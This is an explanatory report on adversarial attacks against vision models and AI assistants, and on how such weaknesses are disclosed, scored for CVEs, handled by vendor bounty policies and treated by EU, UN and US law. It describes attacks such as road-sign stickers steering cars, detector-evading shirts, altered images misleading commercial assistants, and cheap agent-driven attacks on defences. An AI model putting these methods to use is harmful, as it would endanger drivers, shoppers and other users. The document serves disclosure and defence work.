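The benchmark covers research code, so it doesn't measure how well an agent could attack a commercial product whose code is secret. But in the March tests, an attempt on one defence cost only $0.51 to $3.74. At that price, a company could afford to have an agent attack its own defence before release, and an attacker who obtained the code could do the same.

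### Who pays for this work?

Much of the public money has come from defence and security budgets. In 2019 DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department, announced Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), a programme to find defences that work against many kinds of attack instead of one at a time. GARD supported the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox and promoted training materials that included the Google exercises used in *AutoAdvExBench*. In 2025 DARPA followed with SABER, a programme to build a team that tests AI systems intended for the battlefield by attacking them.

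The institutions behind the main studies in this field show a similar mix of governments, universities and companies:

| Work | Funder or institutions | What it was tested on |
|---|---|---|
| Bunzel | German research ministry | Benchmark scores |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | Lawrence Livermore, a US government laboratory | Benchmark pictures |
| Hamon and Junklewitz | European Commission | A research model and a real stop sign |
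| Carlini and colleagues | Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich | Code from published defences |
| Apruzzese and colleagues | Two universities, Meta, Norton and Robust Intelligence | Records from commercial systems |

Only the study whose institutions included several companies used data from products. These few papers are not a survey of budgets, but the pattern makes sense because a university can download CIFAR-10 for free, while a company shares its phishing detector's logs only with people it trusts.

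Benchmark work may also be slowing. When Bunzel compared the models in July 2026, the newest one on RobustBench dated from 2024. Developers may still be building models without submitting them, and some have clearly moved on to encoders for vision-language models. Still, anyone who wants to know how robust an image classifier can be made today must rely on a two-year-old record.

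## How do researchers report a weakness that cannot simply be patched?

A researcher who finds an adversarial weakness in a product can treat it like an ordinary software flaw by telling the vendor privately, waiting an agreed time, and then publishing. Many researchers publish without telling anyone first. The wait is meant to give the vendor time to repair the product, but no known defence fully removes adversarial weaknesses from a useful vision model, so waiting protects users less than it would with an ordinary flaw. It is also often unclear which company should get the report.

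### From discovery to public notice

Suppose a researcher finds that a malformed picture file lets an attacker take over a web server. Koch, Hartung and colleagues, in *On the Mismatch of Disclosure Practices in Security and Privacy Research*, divide the usual procedure into four steps:

1. Identify the flaw by thinking of a possible attack and testing it.
2. Make sure the attack works repeatedly, and write down how.
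3. Work out who is responsible. This may be the product's developer, the supplier of a component, the platform that distributes the product or a government agency.
4. Send a report that explains how to reproduce the attack, and answer questions while the recipient works on a fix.

The researcher also has to decide when to tell the public. If the researcher never publishes, the vendor can ignore the report. Immediate publication forces the vendor to act but lets attackers use the flaw before it is fixed. Coordinated vulnerability disclosure is a compromise in which the researcher reports the flaw privately and publishes after an agreed delay, called an embargo. To prevent misunderstandings, guidance described by CPO Magazine recommends that companies state in advance how long an embargo they expect and how they credit researchers. A coordinator can help when a flaw affects many vendors or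 when a vendor doesn't answer. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has coordinated disclosures since 1988, according to its handbook, the *CVD Guide*.

A flaw that becomes public usually gets a CVE identifier, a catalogue number that everyone can use to refer to it. Authorised organisations, many of them vendors, assign these numbers. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) give the organisation closest to the product, often its vendor, the first chance to assign one. If the flaw is already public and that organisation refuses or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a supervising body must decide whether the flaw is real and, if so, have someone else assign the number.

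A CVE identifier matters because security teams organise their work around it. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a scanner that finds version 2.2.31 of the Apache web server and can then look up CVE-2017-9788 and prompt the owner to update. The US National Vulnerability Database lists only flaws with a CVE identifier, so US agencies under orders to patch all known vulnerabilities can usually disregard the rest. An identifier is less useful than it used to be, though, because NIST, which runs the database, gave up its goal of fully analysing every entry in April 2026, after submissions had risen by 263% between 2020 and 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *NIST shifts National Vulnerability Database to risk-based triage* (2026).

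### Why learned flaws fit poorly

In the web server example, everyone who installs the corrected version is safe from that attack. In *Securing AI*, a policy brief from Georgetown University, Lohn and Hoffman (2022) explain that this rarely works for machine learning because fixes are expensive and incomplete. In one competition to make image classifiers more robust, the winning team trained its model on more than a billion images. Accuracy fell from 79% to 62%, and altered pictures still fooled the model more than half the time. OpenAI once left a bug in GPT-3 because correcting the training data and retraining would have cost an estimated $4.6 million.

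A partial fix may also protect less than its success rate suggests. Zhang and colleagues point out that even if a defence stopped 95% of attempts, an attacker could simply try several variants. If the attempts were independent, the chance that at least one of 20 variants succeeds would be

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

The vendor may have good reasons to leave the weakness in place. Lohn and Hoffman note that a defence against one attack can make another easier. For example, it may be harder to hide a tank from a model but easier to make a false tank appear. They compare such systems to old software that its maker no longer supports. Britain's National Health Service was badly exposed to the WannaCry attack in 2017 because it still relied on Windows XP. The British government's policy is not to disclose flaws it finds in software that is unsupported or "vulnerable-by-design", because it holds that fixing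 one of many flaws brings no security benefit. If it applied the same reasoning to vision models, it would disclose flaws in almost none of them, and the people who rely on them wouldn't learn of the risk.

Lohn and Hoffman also argue that an attack may work on only one user's system, because some models, such as a phone's face recognition, adapt to their owners. They considered published attacks less dangerous than ordinary exploit code because the attacks often fail outside the laboratory. Neither argument is very reassuring about today's AI assistants. Millions of people use the same version of an assistant, so a picture that fools it for one customer will probably fool it for others. Stickers meant to hide road signs still often fail outside the laboratory, but altered pictures have fooled commercial assistants.

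It is also unclear who is responsible for the flaw. In March 2020 CERT/CC published a notice about all neural networks trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model's parameters step by step to reduce its errors. CERT/CC warned that an attacker who can influence the inputs to such a classifier can force it to make any mistake the attacker chooses, using seconds to weeks of ordinary computing. As one example, it cited a 2019 demonstration in which Tencent's Keen Security Lab made a Tesla change lanes by putting stickers on the road of a closed course.

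CERT/CC knew of no specific practical solution, but it recommended adversarial training and ordinary layers of protection around the model. It notified no vendors because the notice was generic. A carmaker that read the notice would have learned that its cameras were probably vulnerable, but not which products to examine or what a successful attack would look like.

### Could such a flaw have a CVE identifier?

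The notice has an internal CERT/CC number but no CVE identifier. Spring and colleagues, three of whom had helped write it, worked through what would happen if it got one. They began with its severity, using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which rates flaws from 0 to 10 by their reasonable worst case:

| Question | Worst-case answer |
|---|---|
| Where can the attacker act from? | Anywhere on the network |
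| Is the attack difficult? | No, a program can automate it |
| Does the attacker need an account? | No |
| Must a user do anything? | No |
| Does the damage spread beyond the model? | Yes, to the car or robot that uses it |
| Does the system still behave correctly? | No, high impact |
| Does it remain available? | No, a car could crash |
| Does it leak secrets? | No |

The result is 10.0, the maximum. Spring and colleagues considered this score unreasonable and suspected that the scoring system was at fault. A single score for an algorithm has to cover every product that uses it. If the worst consequence were a photo app putting a picture in the wrong album, with a low impact on correctness and no other damage, the same formula would give 5.3. The published notice leaves its severity fields blank, which avoids the problem.

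Flaws in algorithms have received CVE identifiers before. CVE-2004-2761 covers a weakness in MD5, an algorithm that computes short fingerprints of files. But MD5 has a specification that a standards body maintains, and nobody owns gradient descent. The CVE rules called for a single identifier when no secure way of using an algorithm exists, so one number would have covered nearly every neural network in use. Several CERT/CC analysts preferred to call the problem a category of weakness. The catalogue of such categories already has an entry, CWE-1039, for recognition systems that handle adversarial inputs badly. The analysts also objected that many organisations require their staff to fix every flaw with a CVE identifier promptly, which nobody could do here.

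Spring and colleagues then considered giving identifiers to individual trained models. Their example was a T-shirt pattern that hid its wearer from two object detectors, Faster R-CNN and YOLO v2. A notice about this pattern and these detectors could give much more specific advice. A company using one of the detectors to watch an entrance could require uniforms, or switch to infrared cameras, because a heat pattern is harder to make than a printed shirt.

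The disadvantage is that every published model would have an open entry from its first day because, according to Spring and colleagues, all trained models were vulnerable to an attacker who knew how their developers had defended them. They expected no more than several hundred new identifiers a year, compared with about 20,000 for all software in 2019, but feared that some researchers would stop sharing models to avoid the stigma. They made no firm recommendation either way.

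At least one flaw of this kind may already have had a CVE identifier. Apple fixed CVE-2019-8760, a vulnerability in its Face ID system for unlocking phones, by "improving Face ID machine learning models". Disclosure was simpler because Apple owned the model and could update its customers' phones. Apple didn't publish the details, so outsiders can't tell how complete the fix was.

The CVE rules that took effect in August 2026 resolve some of these questions. An organisation may not refuse an identifier solely because the product uses AI, should assign one even if no fix exists, and should lean towards assigning one when the decision is unclear. Two other rules would still exclude many adversarial weaknesses. Physical attacks generally don't count as vulnerabilities unless the product has a security feature meant to resist them, or its maker has a stated claim or policy that it should. Evading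 a detection method widely known to be imperfect doesn't count either, unless the method is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw.

A way to fool a bank's face check should therefore qualify, because the check is a security feature, but a way to get one forbidden picture past an upload filter probably wouldn't. Stickers on a stop sign are harder to classify because the rules' examples of physical attacks involve theft and access to a device's hardware, and someone who alters a sign doesn't touch the car or its computer. An altered product picture doesn't obviously break a rule, but the researcher would have to show that misleading a shopping assistant violates a security policy and isn't just an ordinary wrong answer.

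A new reporting system addresses a different problem, that one weakness can affect many companies. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* describes FLARE-AI, a website where anyone can fill in a form to report an AI flaw to developers, government agencies, incident databases or CERT/CC. CERT/CC can then look for other affected products, contact their makers and issue CVE identifiers. Lauren McIlvenny, who advised the project, said that people who find a flaw often report it to one vendor without checking whether others are affected.

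Disclosure through a coordinator could work well for transfer attacks, which exploit what different companies' models have in common. But companies with closed assistants don't say which image encoders they use, so a coordinator can't look up who is affected and would have to ask each company to try the attack. *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (2024) goes further and proposes a separate procedure for algorithmic flaws, including those that aren't security vulnerabilities, because reporting in this field is ad hoc. That would avoid the argument over what counts as a vulnerability, though someone would still have to decide which company should act.

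### What researchers did in practice

Zhang and colleagues came closest to the standard procedure. On 3 February 2026 they reported their attacks to xAI, the company behind Grok, through its public channel for security reports. They offered a two-month embargo and got no response. They published in May and named every model they had tested. They argued that the weaknesses probably exist whether or not anyone writes about them, and that defenders need the information.

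Their disclosure statement mentions only xAI, which they describe as running the most prominent affected service, although the attacks also worked on models from five other companies. Two of those models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, were released on 5 and 19 February, after xAI had received the report. For an ordinary flaw, researchers can wait until the vendor has repaired the affected version, but here new affected models came out during the embargo.

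xAI's silence doesn't prove that it ignored the report, since it could have tested the pictures without replying. It does mean that Zhang and colleagues couldn't learn whether more time would have helped. With no answer and no prospect of a complete fix, they had little reason to wait longer than they had offered.

Liu and Lao, who tried to hide phrases in faint noise, notified none of the companies behind the leading commercial models, because their attack did not work on those systems. Their decision followed the usual procedure, which requires a reproducible attack before anyone sends a report. But they had tried only one image on one commercial model, so they had little evidence that the companies' models could resist the attack. A short message would have let the companies run a larger test themselves.

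The researchers who tested road signs on four commercial cars made a different compromise, a disclosure agreement that keeps the companies anonymous. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* states only that the cars came from four of five brands marked in a list of best-sellers. Readers know that one of the four models missed stop signs with certain stickers on them, but not which one. The anonymity also rules out a CVE identifier, because every CVE record must name at least one product.

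### How often do papers report disclosure?

Spring and colleagues called the norm in adversarial machine learning "zero notification", meaning that researchers publish without warning the people who develop or use the algorithm. They predicted that this would clash with customs in the security field, where vendors expect time to prepare. Publishing without warning does no harm in much of the research, because researchers who attack a network they trained themselves have nobody to notify.

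The best recent figures come from neighbouring fields. Koch and colleagues looked at papers that had found security or privacy problems, all from ten leading conferences between 2018 and 2025, and checked whether the researchers reported telling those responsible:

| Reported disclosure | Security papers | Privacy papers |
|---|---|---|
| To everyone responsible | 16 | 4 |
| To some of them | 1 | 3 |
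| None | 6 | 12 |
| Total | 23 | 19 |

Two of the six security papers without disclosure gave a reason. In one case the newest version of the software no longer had the flaws, and in the other the owners could not be found because the blockchain was anonymous. The 70% figure for security papers can't be applied to adversarial machine learning. Koch and colleagues found the security papers by searching titles and abstracts for "vulnerability" together with a form of "detect", which would miss many papers that use terms like "attack" and "robustness" instead. None of the ten conferences specialises in machine learning or computer vision, where much of this research appears.

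Koch and colleagues explain the low disclosure rate in privacy research by comparing it with security research. Security researchers can assume that someone will exploit an open flaw, and they can usually identify who should fix it. Privacy researchers often can't do either, so Koch and colleagues doubt that a general duty to disclose would make sense for them. Adversarial machine learning falls between the two fields. A researcher who makes a car brake for a false sign knows whom to contact and why the flaw matters, but one who lowers the accuracy of a public encoder by a few points may not know either.

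Conferences leave most decisions about disclosure to the researchers. NDSS, where the road sign study appeared in 2025, has for years asked researchers who report a potentially high-impact vulnerability to discuss their disclosure plan. In 2026, USENIX Security asks researchers to analyse how their work affects all stakeholders, including companies. ACM CCS began to require an ethics section for work on real-world vulnerabilities only in 2026, and it mentions disclosure as one possible precaution. Koch and colleagues found no such rule at ESORICS in any year they could check.

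Stricter rules could encourage researchers to seek vulnerability identifiers for repetitive work. Koch and colleagues cite earlier research showing that reviewers sometimes treat these identifiers as a sign of important work. If every trained model could have its own identifier, a researcher could collect dozens by running the same old attack on many public models.

### Should researchers publish the attack and name the product?

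Lohn and Hoffman want researchers to release working attacks more often. A security team can identify a vulnerable web server by its version number, but may have to attack its own vision model to find out how vulnerable it is. Other researchers also need the code to repeat a test, and the team that tested the four cars promised to release its code and data.

How much a release helps attackers depends on what they already have. Zhang and colleagues used a published technique and public encoders, so withholding their code would have stopped few people. By naming the models, they warned the companies and everyone who builds on those models. A finished image of a false road sign is more dangerous, because anyone with a printer could use it without understanding how it works. Ma and colleagues made images of this kind that fooled two production cars. Researchers with such an image could send it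 to the manufacturers, publish the method and success rate, and withhold the image until the manufacturers have had time to respond. Other teams could still check the result by making their own images.

Withholding a product's name is harder to defend. Someone who owns a car from one of the five marked brands can't find out whether it is the model that missed stop signs. A determined attacker can find out by renting one car of each brand and testing each for a few hours. Anonymity does hinder casual vandals, who would otherwise know which sticker works on which car, and it may also have made the companies more willing to talk to the researchers. But it prevents outsiders from repeating the test on the same model or checking whether a later update solved the problem. The researchers could keep most of the benefit by promising to withhold the names for a fixed period, such as a year, and then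 publishing them with the software versions they had tested.

A disclosure is only useful to people who can act on it. Lohn and Hoffman expect responsibility to shift from vendors to users, and want disclosures to inform users as well. *Vulnerability Disclosure and Management for AI/ML Systems* makes a similar case for informing organisations that adopt AI, and says too many of them are "oblivious" to the weaknesses. Such warnings help a phone owner, who can turn off face recognition, and an online marketplace, which can compare a product's picture with its description. They do little for shoppers, who can't see the assistant's input, and nothing for a pedestrian in front of a car that has missed a stop sign. Protecting shoppers and pedestrians requires warning a company that can change the product.

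Even if the vendor can't make the model robust, it may be able to make a successful attack less harmful, for example by having the car check a sign against a map before it brakes. An embargo makes sense if it is long enough for the vendor to make such a change. The researcher could ask at the start which measure the vendor plans and when it expects to finish, then publish on that date. If the vendor doesn't answer, the researcher could publish after the period first offered.

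## What do vendors' policies and the law say about such reports?

Few companies mention adversarial examples in their reporting policies. Google and Microsoft have, but they ask for evidence of harm beyond a wrong label. European law will soon require some AI systems to resist such attacks. That requirement doesn't oblige companies to accept researchers' reports, and the laws that do mostly cover other products.

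### A study of 264 AI vendors

A company can publish a disclosure policy that sets out what outside researchers may test and where to send their findings. If it runs a bug bounty, it also pays for valid reports. Many policies include a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who test in good faith and within the rules.

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, looked for such policies at 264 companies whose products have substantial AI capabilities, chosen from product lists by the market research firm Gartner. They searched the main bounty platforms, the web and each company's security.txt, a standard file for listing a website's security contact. They found no way to report a flaw to 96 companies, or 36%. Another 40% paid for reports, 16% accepted them without paying, and the remaining 8% gave little more than an address.

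Only 48 companies, or 18%, mentioned AI vulnerabilities or AI products in these documents. Piao and colleagues found 140 mentions of particular types of AI vulnerability and recorded whether the company accepted reports about them. These are some of the types:

| Type of vulnerability | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Copying a company's model | 9 | 1 |
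| Poisoned training data | 6 | 1 |
| Adversarial examples | 4 | 1 |
| Instructions planted in a model's input | 10 | 4 |
| Jailbreaks, which bypass a model's safety rules | 3 | 8 |
| Invented facts | 1 | 6 |

Companies accepted adversarial examples in four of the five mentions (80%), but one more refusal would reduce that share to 67%. The total is more informative, because it shows that at most five of the 264 companies, or 2%, told researchers whether they wanted such reports.

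A company whose policy doesn't mention AI may still accept reports about it. Cursor, which makes a programming assistant, has fixed AI vulnerabilities although its policy doesn't mention them. Piao and colleagues counted 115 companies that accept vulnerability reports but don't address AI in their policies, and only seven that explicitly refuse reports about AI.

Of the companies that excluded some AI reports, eight wanted more evidence of impact, seven regarded the behaviour as expected, five objected that researchers couldn't reproduce it consistently, and four considered the risk low. Two argued that they couldn't patch the problem. One of them, OpenAI, wrote that problems with a model's security "are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly".

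OpenAI's description fits adversarial weaknesses well. It is a good reason not to pay for every altered picture, since anyone can make thousands. The reports are still worth reading, though, because the company may be able to limit the harm.

The objection about reproducibility depends partly on how the company tests. Suppose an altered picture fools an assistant 60% of the time and the answers vary independently. A company that tries it once has a 60% chance of seeing the failure, but one that tries it five times has a 1 − 0.4⁵, or about 99%, chance of seeing it at least once. Researchers should therefore report the attack's success rate and ask the company to repeat the test.

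Bounties mostly pay similar rewards for AI flaws and other flaws. Of the 33 with public prices for AI reports, 20 used their ordinary scale, nine paid more than for most comparable flaws, and four paid less. None paid more for an AI flaw than for the most severe conventional one.

Legal protection is less common. About 67% of the policies that mentioned AI included a safe harbour, compared with 18% of the others. In total, roughly 54 companies, or one in five of the whole sample, offered one.

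### Do the policies match incidents and research?

Piao and colleagues compared the policies with 320 incidents from the AI Incident Database that involved companies in their sample. Discrimination and toxic content made up 26% of the incidents, AI system failures and limitations made up 25%, and misinformation made up 15%. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft gave a lot of attention to model theft and adversarial examples, but the matching categories accounted for less than 10% of the incidents.

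The research examined, from four leading security conferences between 2020 and 2024, focused mainly on attacks on models, as the policies did. Most reported harm, however, came from text that models generated. The incident database misses attacks that nobody notices, so this mismatch doesn't show that companies focus too much on adversarial examples.

Companies also addressed AI later than researchers did. Piao and colleagues found that 70% of the mentions of AI in policies dated from 2023 and 2024, compared with 46% of the papers and 45% of the incidents. Google and Microsoft published their criteria for adversarial examples in 2023, ten years after Szegedy and colleagues described such examples in deep networks.

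### What Google and Microsoft accept

In its criteria for AI reports, Google (2023) describes an adversarial perturbation as an input that causes a "deterministic, but highly unexpected output". Google accepted a report if an attacker could "reliably trigger a misclassification in a security control" and exploit it, but rejected reports of wrong outputs with no "compelling attack scenario or feasible path to Google or user harm".

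An altered face that unlocks someone else's account would clearly qualify, but a panda that a model labels as a dog would not. The $50 watch that assistants mistook for a Rolex doesn't clearly fit either rule. The mistake could harm users by costing a buyer money, but product recognition isn't a security control. The word "deterministic" also fits poorly, because assistants can answer the same question differently each time.

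Microsoft (2023) uses the term "input perturbation" and requires that the change to a valid input consistently cause errors and have "a demonstrable security impact". Its severity table lists such a flaw as critical if it lets an attacker steal another user's data or act with that user's privileges without the user doing anything, and as important, one level lower, if the user has to click something. If the attacker can only influence the output, Microsoft treats the report as a content issue and assesses it separately.

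Microsoft's table uses the example of an image classifier that mislabels an altered picture. Under the same table, that error alone would be a content issue. Microsoft therefore judges an attack's success at the system level. This is a reasonable way to set priorities, but it leaves the watch example outside Microsoft's security process.

Google offered $100 to $13,337 for these reports, depending on the impact and probability of the attack. Under Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* as of March 2025, the probability score depended partly on whether the victim was likely to notice, which should favour attacks that use faint noise. Reports with the lowest scores earned only public credit. By comparison, Google paid up to $101,010 for a flaw that let an attacker run code on its most sensitive servers.

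The rules also excluded problems that Google already knew about. Researchers could submit a huge number of claims if a company treated each successful adversarial image as a separate problem, but the company would never have to pay for any if it treated them all as one known problem. A practical compromise would be to reward a new method or a new consequence, but not another image made with an old method.

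Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) announced a separate Google bounty for AI in October 2025, in *How we're securing the AI frontier*. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* lists the attacks it covers, such as changing a victim's data, leaking private information and copying a model's parameters. The list doesn't include wrong labels. Google excluded jailbreaks and planted instructions as content problems and asked users to report them through the product. It would probably treat an altered watch picture the same way. The highest basic reward rose to $20,000, but only for attacks that change a victim's account or data in a leading product.

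### Companies that sell vision products

Gartner's nine categories include chatbots, programming assistants, foundation models and data analysis platforms, but none is specifically for cars, security cameras or face recognition. The study therefore has little relevance to most products that researchers attack with printed patterns.

Robovision, a computer vision company, has the clearest policy of refusing such reports. It excludes "Physical & Optical Adversarial Manipulation" that changes a model's answer without exploiting the software around it, and closes these reports automatically. It accepts reports of malformed images that exploit a bug in the image-reading code, and of unauthorised access to a trained model. The exclusion applies even if an image that fools the model would harm a customer more than one that breaks into the server.

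Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, includes its websites and apps in Google's bug bounty but excludes research on its vehicles and the software that drives them. Passengers who tamper with a vehicle's security controls may face legal action. A researcher who makes one of these taxis brake for a false sign could still report this to Waymo, but would get no reward and no promise of protection.

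Tesla offers much more to researchers who want to examine a car. Under its *Product Security* policy, they can apply for approval and register a vehicle for research. Tesla then promises not to sue them, to keep their warranty valid despite software changes, and to make reasonable efforts to restore the software if their research breaks it. The research is limited to the security mechanisms of the infotainment system, the gateway that connects the car's networks, the control computers Tesla develops, and its energy products. A sticker on a stop sign doesn't bypass any of those mechanisms, so it is probably out of scope. Researchers also may not make the vehicle unsafe or endanger others, which rules out testing such a sticker in traffic.

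Other carmakers' policies also emphasize safety. Ford forbids any action that endangers the researcher, other motorists or pedestrians. General Motors promises not to bring civil claims against researchers who follow its rules. BMW Group has a separate bounty for vehicles. These arrangements help someone who finds a way to unlock a car remotely, but a company with a large vehicle bounty may not want reports about how its vision system interprets camera images.

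Mobileye, which supplies camera-based driver assistance to many carmakers, gives an email address in *Report a Vulnerability* and asks for the affected product and a detailed description. The document does not exclude adversarial patterns, but it also does not promise a reward or safe harbour. A researcher can send the report to the company that made the camera system, which may be more useful than writing to each carmaker that installed it.

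ASRG, an automotive security group, mediates between researchers and manufacturers and can assign CVE identifiers. It accepts reports about connected vehicles and embedded systems but excludes physical attacks that require disassembly, so an attack using a printed sign wouldn't be excluded on that ground. ASRG is probably the best route for a researcher whose attack works on several brands.

Phone and component makers' policies also vary. Piao and colleagues place Apple among the companies that include AI in their ordinary policy with little extra guidance, and Samsung and Intel among those whose policies don't address AI. An Intel-branded stereo camera was among those that misjudged distances when researchers projected stripes.

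Researchers can improve the chance that a vendor accepts their report by describing a consequence instead of a wrong label. Most companies recognise "the door opened for the wrong person" as a security failure, but "the similarity score rose" leaves them to work out whether the change has any consequences. For cars, showing a consequence means testing a real vehicle on private land, which costs more than testing a downloaded model.

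### Proposals for a wider reporting system

In 2021 James Dempsey and Andrew Grotto proposed handling AI vulnerabilities through the existing system for software flaws. In *Managing the Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities of Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of their *Vulnerability Disclosure and Management for AI/ML Systems*, Dempsey (2021) writes that existing rules on software flaws should already apply to AI models, because they are software. But he adds that many organisations may not realise this if the rules don't mention AI.

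They recommended assuming that existing disclosure policies cover AI and, at least for a while, saying so explicitly. The US cybersecurity agency CISA, for example, already required federal agencies to have disclosure policies and could announce that these covered AI. Dempsey also wanted AI to appear in federal purchasing contracts and in software bills of materials, which list a product's components.

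Such a list would help with transfer attacks if it named the image encoder. A coordinator who learned that one public encoder was especially easy to exploit could then find the products that use it. The proposal is less helpful on the harder question of when a wrong label counts as a vulnerability. A company could add "including AI" to its policy and still reject every report about an altered picture for lack of security impact.

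Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, the published version of *Coordinated Disclosure for AI*, replace the word "vulnerability" with "flaw", which they define as unexpected model behaviour outside the intent and scope of the model's design. Their proposal has four parts:

1. Developers describe what a model is for, and what it isn't for, in an extended model card, a standard document published with the model.
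2. The scope grows to include common uses that the developer didn't foresee.
3. An independent panel settles disputes between the developer and the person who reports a flaw.
4. Software checks automatically whether others can reproduce it.

Cattell and colleagues also explain why a single error is usually not worth reporting. Everyone expects a spam filter to miss some messages, and its developer learns almost nothing from one miss. A repeatable method for getting past the filter is worth reporting, because retraining on a few more examples may not stop it.

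Under this definition, the Rolex picture would be a flaw if the assistant's model card listed product identification as an intended use. If the company left it out, the second part of the proposal would matter, because shopping advice is a common use anyway. Automatic checking also works well for altered pictures, since a program can submit the same file a hundred times and calculate a failure rate, but it is much less suited to road signs, because somebody has to print the sign and drive towards it.

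The panel is the weak point because companies can ignore its decisions about whether a flaw is real unless they agree in advance to follow them. Cattell and colleagues also note that adversarial examples often get low priority and that simple techniques such as JPEG compression can defeat them. Jia and colleagues' later attacks on commercial assistants mostly survived such compression, so it is no longer a reason to give attacks on assistants low priority.

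More recent proposals focus on flaws that affect several companies. Under these proposals, researchers would use a standard report form, and developers would offer safe harbour to outside testers and run disclosure programmes that pass on reports of transferable flaws. Piao and colleagues add that a company whose app depends on another company's model should either forward relevant reports or name the supplier, so that researchers can write to it directly.

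Safe harbour is harder to arrange for adversarial flaws because a company can promise only that it won't take legal action itself. Researchers who test one image on assistants from six companies need that promise from each, and a carmaker's promise doesn't bind the police if someone puts a sticker on a public stop sign.

### Duties to resist attacks and duties to accept reports

A law may require a product to withstand attacks, require its maker to listen to people who find weaknesses, or both. Four sets of rules matter most for vision products:

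| Rules | Products covered | Must resist attacks | Must accept outside reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | High-risk AI systems | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 | No |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Most connected hardware and software | Yes, from December 2027 | Yes, from December 2027 |
| UN Regulation 155 | Vehicles in countries that apply it | Yes | Not explicitly |
| US law on medical devices | Devices with software that can connect to the internet | Yes | Yes |

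Article 15 of the AI Act is the only one of the four that names adversarial examples, which it defines as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". The definition doesn't require a digital change, so it includes printed patterns. Providers must, where appropriate, take measures to prevent, detect and respond to such inputs. These measures can include protection outside the model and don't have to stop every attack.

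Article 15 is the only article that describes these attacks, but it doesn't cover many of the products on which researchers have tried them. It applies to high-risk systems, which generally include camera systems that pick people out of a crowd by their faces. A system that only confirms that someone is who they claim to be, such as a bank's face check, is exempt from that category, and upload filters and shopping assistants aren't on the high-risk list as such. Cars come under separate vehicle legislation, so Article 15 doesn't apply to them directly, although the European Commission must take its requirements into account when it writes certain vehicle rules.

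The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, also postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses the act lists, such as face recognition in crowds, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

Providers of high-risk systems will have to report serious incidents to the authorities, such as a malfunction that causes a death. A researcher's demonstration isn't such an incident, but it could still have legal consequences, because a provider must correct a system that it has reason to believe breaks the rules. A well-documented report would make it hard for the provider to deny having such a reason.

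Separate rules cover the large models behind AI assistants. Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk have had to carry out adversarial testing and report serious incidents. The testing is meant to find large-scale risks, such as help with weapons, so a company could comply without checking whether its assistant can tell a cheap watch from a Rolex.

### Connected products in Europe

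The Cyber Resilience Act covers home security cameras, phones and many robots, but not cars or medical devices, which have their own rules. It defines a vulnerability broadly, as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit. If a pattern can stop a security camera from noticing an intruder, that weakness seems to fit, although the act doesn't mention adversarial examples and regulators could read the definition more narrowly.

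Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report a vulnerability once they learn that a malicious actor has exploited it. They must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a corrective measure becoming available. These reports go to a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency, not to the public. Manufacturers don't have to report a successful laboratory attack, because a researcher testing their own camera isn't a malicious actor. If burglars used the same attack, the manufacturer would have to report it, but only if someone had worked out why the camera failed.

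Cattell and colleagues note in their review of disclosure rules that, from 11 December 2027, manufacturers must also have a coordinated disclosure policy and a contact address for reports. Manufacturers will have to publish information about a vulnerability once they have released a security update that fixes it, so this duty may never apply to an adversarial weakness that has no complete fix.

The act will also forbid selling a product with known exploitable vulnerabilities. A vulnerability is exploitable only if an adversary could use it effectively under practical operational conditions. Without that condition, the rule could ban almost every camera with a neural network. A pattern that works only from one angle in a laboratory wouldn't meet the standard, but one that works reliably at a front door might. Whether a weakness has legal consequences could therefore depend on the realistic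 tests that researchers have called for.

### Vehicles

UN Regulation 155 requires carmakers to run a system for managing cybersecurity throughout a vehicle's life. They must identify threats, protect the vehicle against them, monitor attacks and report the results to the approval authority at least once a year. The regulation has applied to all new vehicles in the European Union since July 2024.

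The regulation seems to cover a sticker on a stop sign, because the driver faces the same danger whether or not an attack alters the car. Its list of threats includes manipulating the information a sensor collects, with the example of a magnet held near a gearbox sensor, and showing a false sign to a camera does much the same thing. An approval authority could disagree, since the regulation defines cybersecurity as protection from threats to electrical or electronic components, which suggests that a sticker is excluded because it changes no component.

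Even on that reading, a carmaker may assess the risk, conclude that it is low and do little. The regulation doesn't require carmakers to publish the annual report or run a programme for outside researchers, so the person who found a weakness may never learn what the company decided.

The United States doesn't apply this regulation. Voluntary cybersecurity guidance from its road safety agency, NHTSA (2022), has a section on sensor vulnerability risks, with altered road signs among the examples. Manufacturers must, however, report a defect within five working days of deciding that it affects safety. A sign that makes a car brake hard in traffic could reveal such a defect. The manufacturer makes the first judgement, and a researcher who disagrees can complain to the agency.

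### Medical devices

Since March 2023, US law has required companies seeking approval for a medical device with software that can connect to the internet to show reasonable assurance that the device is secure. They must also submit a plan for handling vulnerabilities found after sale, including a procedure for coordinated disclosure.

The law doesn't specify whether altering a scan file to fool diagnostic software counts as exploiting a vulnerability. Such an attack is more likely than one using a printed pattern. In draft guidance from January 2025, the Food and Drug Administration listed model evasion among the cybersecurity threats to AI-enabled devices, so a manufacturer that dismissed the subject entirely would be taking a risk. But draft guidance isn't binding, and the agency could decide that protecting the hospital's files is enough.

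### Copyright and hacking laws

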